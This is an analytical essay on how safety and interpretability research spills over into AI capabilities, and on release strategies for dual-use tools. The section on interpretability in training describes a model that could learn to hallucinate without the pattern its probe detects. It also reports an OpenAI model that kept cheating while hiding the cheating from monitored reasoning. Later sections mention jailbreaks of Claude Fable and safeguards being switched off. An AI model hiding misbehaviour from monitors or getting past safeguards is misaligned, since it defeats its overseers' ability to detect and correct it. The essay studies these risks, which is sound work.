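H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos) is a replacement for attention, the operation that compares each token with all the earlier ones in a Transformer, the standard kind of language model. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by carrying a fixed-size summary forward from token to token. They need much less compute for long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than Transformers at language.

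*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used a finding from Anthropic to work out why state space models did worse than Transformers at language modelling. Anthropic's researchers had described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". Anthropic's researchers argued that this mechanism explains most of a Transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

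Fu and colleagues therefore tested state space models on two small tasks of this kind. In the recall task, a model reads pairs such as *a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1*, then sees *a* again and has to answer *2*. The existing models did badly, and the team designed H3 to pass:

output = Q × S₂(S₁(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, S₁ and S₂ are state space models, and × multiplies matching numbers. S₁ stores the last few tokens. When the model processes *2*, S₁ holds the *a* before it, so the first multiplication passes the *2* to S₂, which stores it. When *a* appears again, the second multiplication outputs the stored *2*.

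The team then trained small models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Type of layer | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
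| Attention (Transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3's design started with an interpretability finding, and on its own H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer. The tasks were an imperfect guide to how well a model predicts text, though, since S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both but predicted text worse.

The last column gives weaker support for H3. An H3 hybrid with two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0 points, but a hybrid made from the older Gated State Spaces beat it by 0.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from mixing two kinds of layer, which other researchers had already tried.

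The H3 hybrid kept an advantage at 2.7 billion parameters, with a perplexity of 5.4 on a public collection of text, compared with 5.7 for EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer when the prompt was long, and about 1.5 times as fast when it was short. But the speed came from the fixed-size summary that all state space models have, not from the interpretability finding.

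### What became of H3

Two successors to H3 followed within a year. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalized H3, again guided by tasks from interpretability research. At 335 million parameters, their model matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) simplified the H3 design and made what the model remembers or forgets depend on each token's content. They used the induction task to explain the flaws in earlier designs. Mamba with three billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size. *Zoology* (2023) uses the term "mechanistic design" for this approach of turning findings about a network's mechanisms into new architectures.

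*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* predicted that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. The prediction was right about H3 but looks too confident about related architectures. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 of the strongest open-weight models available in September 2026. Five of them have layers that carry a fixed-size state forward, as H3 did. In Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model, these make up three of every four layers. All 11 models still have some form of attention, so the newer layers have supplemented it rather than replaced it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) presents another open model, which combines Mamba with a Transformer.

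The claim that no such advance survives at scale is therefore out of date. It is much harder to say how much of this success came from interpretability. The fixed-state layers in Qwen and Kimi owe a good deal to research from 2020 and 2021, before Anthropic described induction heads. However, they also forget old information in a way similar to Mamba's second version. The recall task is older still, and *Zoology* mentions tests of neural networks on versions of it in 2014.

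Anthropic's finding gave designers a reason to think that a model's score on this toy task mattered for real language. Without it, they might have taken longer to notice the weakness. But companies badly wanted to process long texts more cheaply, so somebody would probably have found the weakness before long anyway. Nobody seems to have estimated the delay. Companies rarely publish the designs of their closed models, so H3's relatives may be either more or less common among those models than among models with published designs.

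Some later designs depend more directly on interpretability because they need some way of telling what each attention head does. Tan and colleagues describe DuoAttention, which identifies the heads that retrieve distant information and restricts the others to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. HydraHead converts the less important heads to a fixed-state mechanism and may keep full attention in only one head out of eight. But the leading open models that mix mechanisms do so layer by layer, so they don't seem to have adopted this head-by-head approach.

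### Improvements from studying attention

Potts counts improvements like H3 as successes and complains that interpretability gets too little credit for them. In the earliest example on his list, from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a better image classifier by using a method that shows what a classifier responds to. More recently, researchers noticed that image models were storing information in unimportant parts of the picture, and improved the models by adding spare "register" tokens to hold it.

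Potts also credits long-running research on attention in general. Researchers found attention sinks, which are tokens, often at the start of the text, that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. DuoAttention keeps the first few tokens for this reason. Others studied how Transformers track word order, identified the limits of numbering each position, and developed schemes that helped make today's very long prompts possible. According to Potts, making the old scheme bigger would not have been enough.

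Handling long prompts is a major gain in capability, so if Potts is right, the claim that nothing major has come from interpretability is wrong. But his broad definition of interpretability includes informal analysis, intuition and experiments by people trying to build better models. The 2023 commenters mostly meant mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations, which safety groups had done much to develop. Developers would have studied word order in Transformers regardless of what safety groups published. The record of mechanistic interpretability is therefore more relevant to a safety-motivated organization deciding about its own work, and the best-documented spillover from it is H3 and its successors. Potts also had a reason to count successes generously, because he was writing to win over sceptics for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organized.

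### Interpretability in training

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants interpretability research to aim at improving models. Its *intentional design* essay proposes using interpretability to guide training, so that models come to share our values. *Features as Rewards* describes the company's first demonstration, which deals with hallucinations.

It starts with a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations and estimates whether a claim the model has just made is false. During reinforcement learning, the model practises correcting or withdrawing doubtful claims, and the probe's estimates determine its reward. This replaces a person or a second large model checking each answer, which would cost much more. Goodfire tried it on Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate, and the company found no unwanted effects on its other abilities.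 (Hendrycks has proposed measuring spillover in a similar way, by tracking general ability alongside safety.)

Many safety researchers object to this kind of training because it can make the detector unreliable. The probe detects a pattern that goes along with false claims. Training could teach the model to make fewer false claims or to make them without the pattern, and the reward would be the same either way. In the second case, the model would still hallucinate, but the probe would no longer detect it. OpenAI saw a related failure in 2025 when it penalized a model for mentioning cheating in its written reasoning. The model kept cheating but mentioned it less.

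Goodfire answers that its probe still worked as a monitor after training. It worked well enough that using it to guide the model during extra computing time improved the answers further. This is evidence against the objection, but it comes from one behaviour in one fairly small model. Failure would be more worrying in a probe for deception, because people can check a false date against an encyclopedia but have no such reference for a model's intentions. Developers can reduce the risk by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, where training can't change the activations, or by keeping a second probe out of training.

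Goodfire's result also shows that safety and capability are hard to separate here. A model that invents fewer facts is safer for a patient asking about a drug and a better product for the company selling it. Goodfire has commercial reasons to care about both. In the Cognitive Revolution episode *Don't Fight Backprop*, its co-founders discussed how to balance alignment research with running a public-benefit business. If the method works on larger models, AI developers will adopt it whether or not they care about alignment.

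### Tools and insights

The documented spillovers in this field came mostly from insights rather than tools. Fu and colleagues relied on Anthropic's published description of induction heads and needed no special software. Misuse has also started from insights, as people have used a published finding about how models refuse requests to build tools that remove safeguards from open-weight models.

Download counts are a poor measure of spillover, because a tool tends to help many users a little, while an insight may help one well-funded lab a lot. In an invented example, a library for reading activations saves 2,000 researchers a week of work each per year, or about 40 years of work in total, spread over universities, small companies and safety groups. In the same example, a paper explains why networks waste part of their training, and a lab that spends $5 billion a year on computing uses it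 to save 2%, or $100 million a year.

Leading companies mostly don't need outside tools, because they can write their own, but they may benefit from an insight that nobody there has had. They also have the engineers to test a new idea within days. Universities can use the same idea, but they can't apply it to a model that costs billions to train.

Secrecy also does more harm to tools than to insights. In reply to Soares, a commenter argued that people underestimate this harm when they imagine one brilliant discovery solving interpretability. Software gets better because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things. That is hard to dispute, since TransformerLens would be far less useful if only its developers had used it. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for good public libraries that let everyone look inside their models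 and improve them. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much those six months matter.

The distinction between tools and findings has limits, because people use tools to produce findings. Goodfire's published autoencoders for a reasoning model include features for backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. These features could help a safety researcher check whether the model's written reasoning reflects what it is actually doing, but they could also help a developer look for ways to improve its reasoning. An organization that finds a way to do this can keep it private, but once its tools are public, it can't stop others from using them to find the same method.

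## How much a small speed-up in capabilities matters

One commenter would have accepted capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for good interpretability libraries, but was thinking of a whole field's software. A single release probably brings capabilities forward by much less. The amount depends on what share of AI research the tool helps with, how much faster it makes that share, and how soon somebody else would have published something similar.

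### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a safety group releases an evaluation harness that helps with 2% of the work AI developers do and makes that part 10% faster. Overall progress speeds up by about 2% × 10% = 0.2%. If developers would otherwise have taken three years to reach some milestone, such as an AI system that can replace a company's research staff, they now reach it about two days sooner.

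If someone else would have published a similar harness four months later, the release affects progress only during those four months, and the milestone comes about six hours sooner.

Suppose the harness also makes safety researchers 5% more productive, because they spend more of their time testing models and fewer of them have engineers to write their own software. Over three years, the safety field gains about 55 days of work and loses two days because the milestone comes sooner. If a substitute for the harness appears after four months, the field gains six days and loses six hours.

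Developers may still save more hours in total, because there are so many more of them. If 50,000 people build AI and 1,000 work on safety, a 0.2% gain equals the work of 100 people and a 5% gain equals the work of 50. But the sizes of the two fields cancel out if the aim is to finish as much safety work as possible before the milestone:

Safety work finished = (1 + s) / (1 + c) × the amount without the release

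Here s is how much the release speeds up the safety field, and c is how much it speeds up capabilities research. The release helps whenever s is larger than c. In the example, the safety field finishes about 4.8% more work.

The formula counts time as useful only for safety research. Governments need time too, and a better harness doesn't help them pass laws. Two days can also matter a great deal. If an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of human extinction by two percentage points, two extra days would lower it by about 0.01 points, which is nearly 900,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. It is therefore reasonable to object to even a tiny speed-up. But the same stakes apply to the safety work that a group gives up by withholding the harness.

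### Assumptions that reverse the result

In the cases below, the milestone is three years away and nobody else publishes a substitute.

| Case | Capabilities research speeds up by | Milestone comes sooner by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 0.2% | 2 days |
| The tool removes half of a bottleneck | 11% | 110 days |
| Fifty groups each release a tool like the original one | 10.5% | 104 days |
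| AI agents do 40% of the research and the tool makes them 10% faster | 4% | 42 days |
| The same, with feedback from better agents | 8% | 81 days |

In the bottleneck case, the step the tool helps with is still only 2% of the labour, but every experiment has to wait for it, and it takes up 20% of the time from idea to result. Halving the wait shortens the whole cycle by 10%. Even with a 5% gain, safety researchers would finish about 5.5% less work before the milestone. A publisher should therefore ask what developers are waiting for as well as how many hours they would save.

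If fifty groups each accept a 0.2% speed-up as negligible, the milestone comes more than three months sooner. The safety benefits add up too, so the combined speed-up is a problem mainly when those benefits overlap or don't exist. Ten good harnesses don't help safety researchers or developers ten times as much as one, but fifty different tools that each save developers some time could produce nearly the full combined speed-up.

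The last two cases matter more as AI does more of the research. A better agent framework speeds up every agent that uses it, so the share of work it affects could be far above 2%. Faster research also produces better agents sooner, which speeds up research further. If every 1% of extra speed eventually leads to another 0.5%, an initial gain of 4% grows to 8%. Safety researchers can use the same framework, so s would rise too, but probably by less if they can afford far fewer agents.

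The strength of this feedback is uncertain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into steps: a more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model. The second step may be the weakest, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Davidson thinks recent progress shows that this limit is not yet severe, but doesn't rule out that it will become so. If it does, a tool that saves engineers' time will matter less, and a training library that saves computing power will matter more.

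### The pace today

A 0.2% gain would add to progress that is already very fast. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, two extra days of progress would lengthen a 27-hour horizon to about 27 hours and 20 minutes.

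AI agents now contribute directly to this progress. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. These tasks would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

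METR also examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, probably mostly because of AI assistance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.7. They now expect an AI system that companies would prefer to their whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If that system is one year away, the harness in the example brings it forward by about 17 hours instead of two days.

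*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Naam looked at how long a task models can complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's real research, and found that METR's trend would predict a length 33 times too long. If real research is that much messier than benchmarks, people will keep doing much of it for longer, and the three-year example is closer to the truth.

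### Whether AI companies still need outside tools

A public harness probably saves a company with good coding agents much less than it would have in 2023, because the agents can write an ordinary harness themselves. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents had become so useful for fixing problems with internal research software that one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers.

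Safety groups have coding agents too, but usually less money to run them. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 a year at 250 working days. A ten-person safety group would need about $6 million a year to match that. Coding agents may therefore have reduced c more than s, which strengthens the case for releasing ordinary tools.

But agents are still bad at some of the work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed about 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models. Outside software that handled this work well could save even a leading company time. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the first half of the year.

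Good tests are hard to replace as well. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is another reason to think companies gain more from a safety group's agent tasks than from its harness.

### Whether faster progress is bad

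The inequality s > c is a simple version of an older idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the order in which technologies arrive matters, so people should speed up those that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a principle for funders and governments. It gives the example of low-emission technologies, which people prioritized because they reduce the harm from existing technologies. By this principle, a group can accept some capability spillover if its tool advances protection more. A test for deception looks like a good candidate for release and a training library looks like a poor one, while an agent framework could be either.

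Christiano's argument for openness relies more on timing. In 2023, companies were spending billions on larger models and comparatively little on agents, so he thought improving agents early would leave fewer easy gains for later, when models would be more dangerous.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up AI by one day, about half a day would be regained later, with anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. A day at that later stage would be worth about two now, since researchers could study more dangerous systems directly. For the harness that brings AI forward by two days, one day would be regained later and be worth two now, so there would be no net loss. If no time were regained, the loss would be two days. If 0.9 days were regained for each day lost, there would be a net gain worth 1.6 of today's days.

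These guesses fit agents less well in 2026. Christiano expected speed-ups to give back the most time in neglected areas, because investment there could still grow, and less than average in heavily funded ones. Agents are no longer neglected, so improving them now probably gives back much less than half a day. Christiano also liked agents because they work in steps that people can read. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning over whole tasks, which rewards results whether or not the steps make sense to a person. Reinforcement learning has since driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, so the commenter seems at least partly right.

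Christiano's argument for sharing test results has held up better. People who build models already know roughly what they can do, so publishing results mostly informs everyone else, including policymakers. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are five to ten times the harm from faster progress. This supports releasing evaluation harnesses and test tasks, but not deliberately trying to speed up agents, which Christiano strongly discouraged as a way to improve safety.

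A related argument is that good public tools reveal what existing models can already do. *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* describes the hidden capability as roughly a model's capability multiplied by the difference between what the best possible interface would add and what today's interface adds. As long as that difference is large, the public and lawmakers underestimate AI, and people who warn about it have trouble raising money or changing policy. Releasing a better interface gives the public and lawmakers a more accurate view of AI.

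The writer showed a draft to the AI model Claude, which objected that people who see a more powerful AI might decide to build one. Claude added that many researchers already believe AI could cause human extinction and work on capabilities anyway. The writer found no good answer. Tamsin Leake made a similar objection in the comments, arguing that one strong group that reacts by building dangerous AI could do more damage than many frightened people could prevent. The writer replied that the hidden capability would become known eventually, and Leake answered that a delay still gives people time to prepare.

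Even experts have underestimated how much AI speeds up AI research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's estimate for Anthropic surprised many of them, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% in 2026. A better public interface would not have corrected this, because much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had not released. Even METR couldn't publish most of what it found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic removed details which "could accelerate other AI developers". The public might now learn more from access to companies' internal data than from another open tool.

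Some people think safety groups should not add to AI progress at all. Leake comes close to this view and considers it harmful to spread even general insights about AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A safety group that asks for the same while publishing faster training code will have trouble persuading others.

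A strict rule against speeding up capabilities would be easy to follow, and it would stop fifty groups from each excusing a small speed-up. It would also forbid nearly every useful tool, including the harness whose percentage benefit to safety researchers is 25 times its benefit to developers. The rule makes more sense for a training library, which mainly helps developers and has a small or speculative safety benefit.

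### Attempts to measure spillover

Researchers have tried to measure spillover instead of arguing about it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose measuring how much a new safety method improves both a safety goal, such as noticing unusual inputs, and general abilities, such as accuracy at recognizing images. A method that raises only the safety score clearly favours safety. If both scores rise, the researcher has to show that the balance between them improved.

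Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that cautious researchers avoid general capability gains altogether. They consider the objection that some safety problems can be studied only with more capable models, but reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require such models and that safety researchers can rely on everyone else to advance capabilities. They do not regard capabilities as bad in themselves, since a more capable model can avoid some accidents and cause others.

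In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They collected scores from 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and MATH, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. They compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety benchmark, which was scored so that higher meant safer.

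| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
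| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability, so a company could raise these scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Safety work is most clearly needed where the correlations are negative, because those problems get worse as models improve.

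The results were hard to predict from a benchmark's description. For example, Ren and colleagues tested calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5% when they scored it in one common way, but only 20.1% when they scored it in another. A group that adds tests to a public harness could calculate such correlations to check which tests would reward developers for safety and which for general ability.

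However, a high correlation shows only that more capable models get better safety scores. It doesn't show that safety work makes models more capable, or how much sooner a more capable model will arrive if someone publishes a test. The study also leaves out transparency research, including interpretability, because that area had no well-established benchmarks.

Neither approach measures the effect of a tool. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare a model with and without a new method, but a harness doesn't change the model. A harness speeds up AI only when people use it to work faster or to choose what to improve. Their test would also have found no effect on capabilities from Anthropic's discovery of induction heads, which didn't itself change any model but later helped Fu and colleagues design H3.

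A publisher could replace the invented 10% in the example with a measured figure by timing engineers on the same job with the new tool and with the best public alternative. It would have to estimate the 2% by asking developers how they spend their time, and the four months by looking at what other groups are building. The effect on overall progress would be far too small to observe directly. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only narrow the company's acceleration to between 1.5 and 2.8 times its earlier rate, a range hundreds of times as wide as a 0.2% gain.

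## Restricted, delayed and partial release

A group that can't tell whether a release would do more good than harm has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could give the tool only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked (vetted access), hold it back for a few months, release it in stages, or publish the results and keep the code private. The group's control over misuse depends largely on where the tool runs. If our research group hosts its agent framework on its own servers, it can close an abuser's account the same day. If it sends out the files, it has to rely on every recipient's honesty and security.

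### Cobalt Strike

Criminals obtained Cobalt Strike, a program security teams use to imitate an intruder, even though the company selling it vetted buyers. Around 2020 a licence cost about $3,500 per user per year. Customers ran the program on their own computers, so one dishonest or careless customer could leak it. Criminals used older versions with the licence check removed, which they got from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

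Microsoft reported that criminals used a cracked copy in the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, in which they took over more than 80% of its IT system. Over two years, attackers used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices. According to TechTarget, ransomware families associated with cracked copies were used in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries.

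Fortra, which bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, went to court alongside Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which healthcare organizations share threat warnings. SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) describes the court order that let them seize domains criminals used with the tool. Their case rested partly on copyright, an argument that the developer of an MIT-licensed tool could hardly make. In July 2024 a police operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them went offline.

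In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains. On average, illegal copies now came down within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks worldwide.

Fortra was reporting on its own campaign, and some attackers may simply have hidden their servers better. But Cobalt Strike also became much rarer in Mandiant's investigations. About half of that fall came before the court order, since its share of cases was already down to 15% in 2022. In August 2022 Microsoft's researchers noticed attackers replacing Cobalt Strike with Sliver, a free framework from the security company Bishop Fox. By 2025 some ransomware groups were using the free AdaptixC2. Attackers had therefore started switching to free substitutes before the crackdown, and nobody has shown how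 many switched because of it.

The restrictions still had some effect after the tool leaked. In 2022, Google found that cracked copies were usually at least one version behind the one on sale, so it could publish 165 detection rules for the old versions without setting off alarms for paying customers. If everyone had used the same free download, defenders would have found it harder to tell criminals from testers. But a small safety group could not easily repeat Fortra's campaign, which needed lawyers, Microsoft's help and police in several countries.

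### GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release with its text generator GPT-2. In February 2019 it published a paper and the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would mass-produce fake news and spam with it. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November. In the meantime, OpenAI had universities study possible misuse and built a detector that recognized about 95% of the largest model's text.

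Others were already rebuilding the model from the paper. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, announced that he had trained a model of the same size and would publish it. He decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and his model turned out to be weaker than the original. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

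OpenAI's caution therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. Leahy might well have published if OpenAI had, so his decision not to publish supports Shevlane and Dafoe's view that publishers shouldn't treat one another's releases as inevitable. But he could not stop Gokaslan and Cohen, who thought anyone with bad intentions and $50,000 could do the same.

It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse before the final release, and the feared flood of fake news did not come afterward. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* notes that disinformation turned out to be limited by other factors. For example, a propagandist still needs an audience, and could already hire writers cheaply.

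Staged release works best when problems show up early and grow gradually. A publisher who sees a problem can cancel the next stage, whereas the developer of ARTEX had already released everything by the time he withdrew it. But if a tool becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, harmless early stages will give false reassurance. Stages are also harder to define for an agent framework than for a model that comes in four sizes. The group might release last year's version first, or offer the framework to ten organizations, then a hundred, then everyone.

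### Publishing part of the work

ARC Evals published its results without its agents, and Broadley soon built a similar agent. Publishing only the results holds back readers who can't write the code themselves, but only until someone else writes and shares it. Coding agents have probably shortened that delay. Withholding the code also prevents honest readers from checking whether a surprising result came from a mistake in it.

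A group can also publish most of a tool and leave out the most dangerous component. Our research group could release the part that runs tasks and records results but withhold the instructions for finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker would then have to write the missing part or find it elsewhere. SATAN, for instance, left out the attacks, but programs that automated some of those attacks were soon widespread.

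Adding a safeguard to a complete program protects much less than leaving out a component, which takes an attacker real work to replace. The image generator Stable Diffusion was published in 2022 with a filter for sexual images, and users switched the filter off with a small change to the code.

Publishers can release detection rules with a tool, which can help everyone whose security software adopts them without restricting honest users. Litvak's advice to build unusual values into a tool is one version of this. The publisher of an agent framework could also release recordings of test attacks, so that security companies can see what the agents do on a victim's network. Attackers can change the patterns these rules detect, but the Cobalt Strike case showed that many keep using old copies of a tool.

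Licence terms apply to everyone too, but they only stop people who obey them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A licence might do more against capability spillover than against misuse, because a large AI company has lawyers and something to lose by breaking the terms. The group could, for example, forbid the use of its training library for models above a certain size. But the company could still read the code and write its own version, and universities might avoid a library whose terms they had to interpret.

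### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic now vets access to particular abilities instead of to a whole model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two models launched in June 2026 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers look for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to approved organizations.

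Anthropic expected the classifiers to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request, though UK AISI had made progress towards one.

Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write an exploit. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the controls ended after 19 days. Anthropic said that the researchers' method had revealed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that a new classifier blocked it more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

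Anthropic could replace the classifier for every user at once because the model runs on servers that it or its partners control. Fortra, by contrast, needed two years to get rid of most of the cracked copies. Running the model on those servers also let the government take Mythos away from defenders who were using it, whereas a hospital that had downloaded a tool would have kept it. Officials approved the return of Mythos to some US organizations shortly before the controls ended.

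Anthropic has since had to adjust the filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests Fable blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology. Evidently most of the original blocks had not seemed worth the burden on biologists. Since November, security teams and life scientists have been able to apply for access through separate verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Ordinary scientists seem to lose little by using the public model, which scored 74.6% on one test of scientific work, compared with 75.3% for the restricted one.

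Vetting can fail even when nobody receives a copy of the model. Tech Brew (2026) reported that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced that only selected organizations could use it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information that hackers had leaked earlier to guess where to find the model. Fortune (2026) reported about two weeks later that the group still had access but had not used the model for attacks. A publisher can close an abused account only after noticing the abuse.

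Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release its Astra model widely but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. A safety group could offer an agent framework in the same way, if it could pay for servers and for people to check applicants. Users would then have to send the group their data, and a bank might refuse to test its network through another organization's computers.

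### The cryptography findings

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that Claude had helped discover. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and one on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did not expose any to attackers.

Anthropic handled a later discovery very differently. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected methods, explain the attacks or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping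 develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Partial disclosure suits this case unusually well. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and don't have these weaknesses. A bank can make the switch without knowing how the attack works. The new standards also existed before the weaknesses were discovered, so an attacker can't study them to work out what the weaknesses are, as they could with an ordinary patch.

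Rivals did learn from the statement that there are weaknesses to find, and two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that others could too. Switching also takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years, but now aim to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. The switch won't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored in the hope of reading them later.

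*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, welcomed coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academics when owners need time to protect systems in use. But she argued that people trust today's encryption because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

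The US government reportedly wanted to go further and asked the companies to pause this research, though it was unclear whether all of them did (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview makes that fear reasonable. If they are right, Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and discovery is less useful, because a company that keeps a finding secret may still have it stolen. A pause would leave less to steal, but defenders might then learn of the next weakness from an attacker. Since at least two companies have already made such discoveries, continuing the research under much tighter security seems better than stopping it.

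### What restriction costs

Restrictions leave out people who would have used the tool well. Project Glasswing left out most defenders, even after Anthropic added about 150 organizations. According to Tech Brew, CISA reportedly lacked access to Mythos Preview when the Discord group had it. Publishers also tend to select organizations they already know. A student in Nairobi who wants to learn penetration testing can't easily prove a legitimate purpose or pay $3,500, while a criminal can avoid both requirements by buying a cracked copy.

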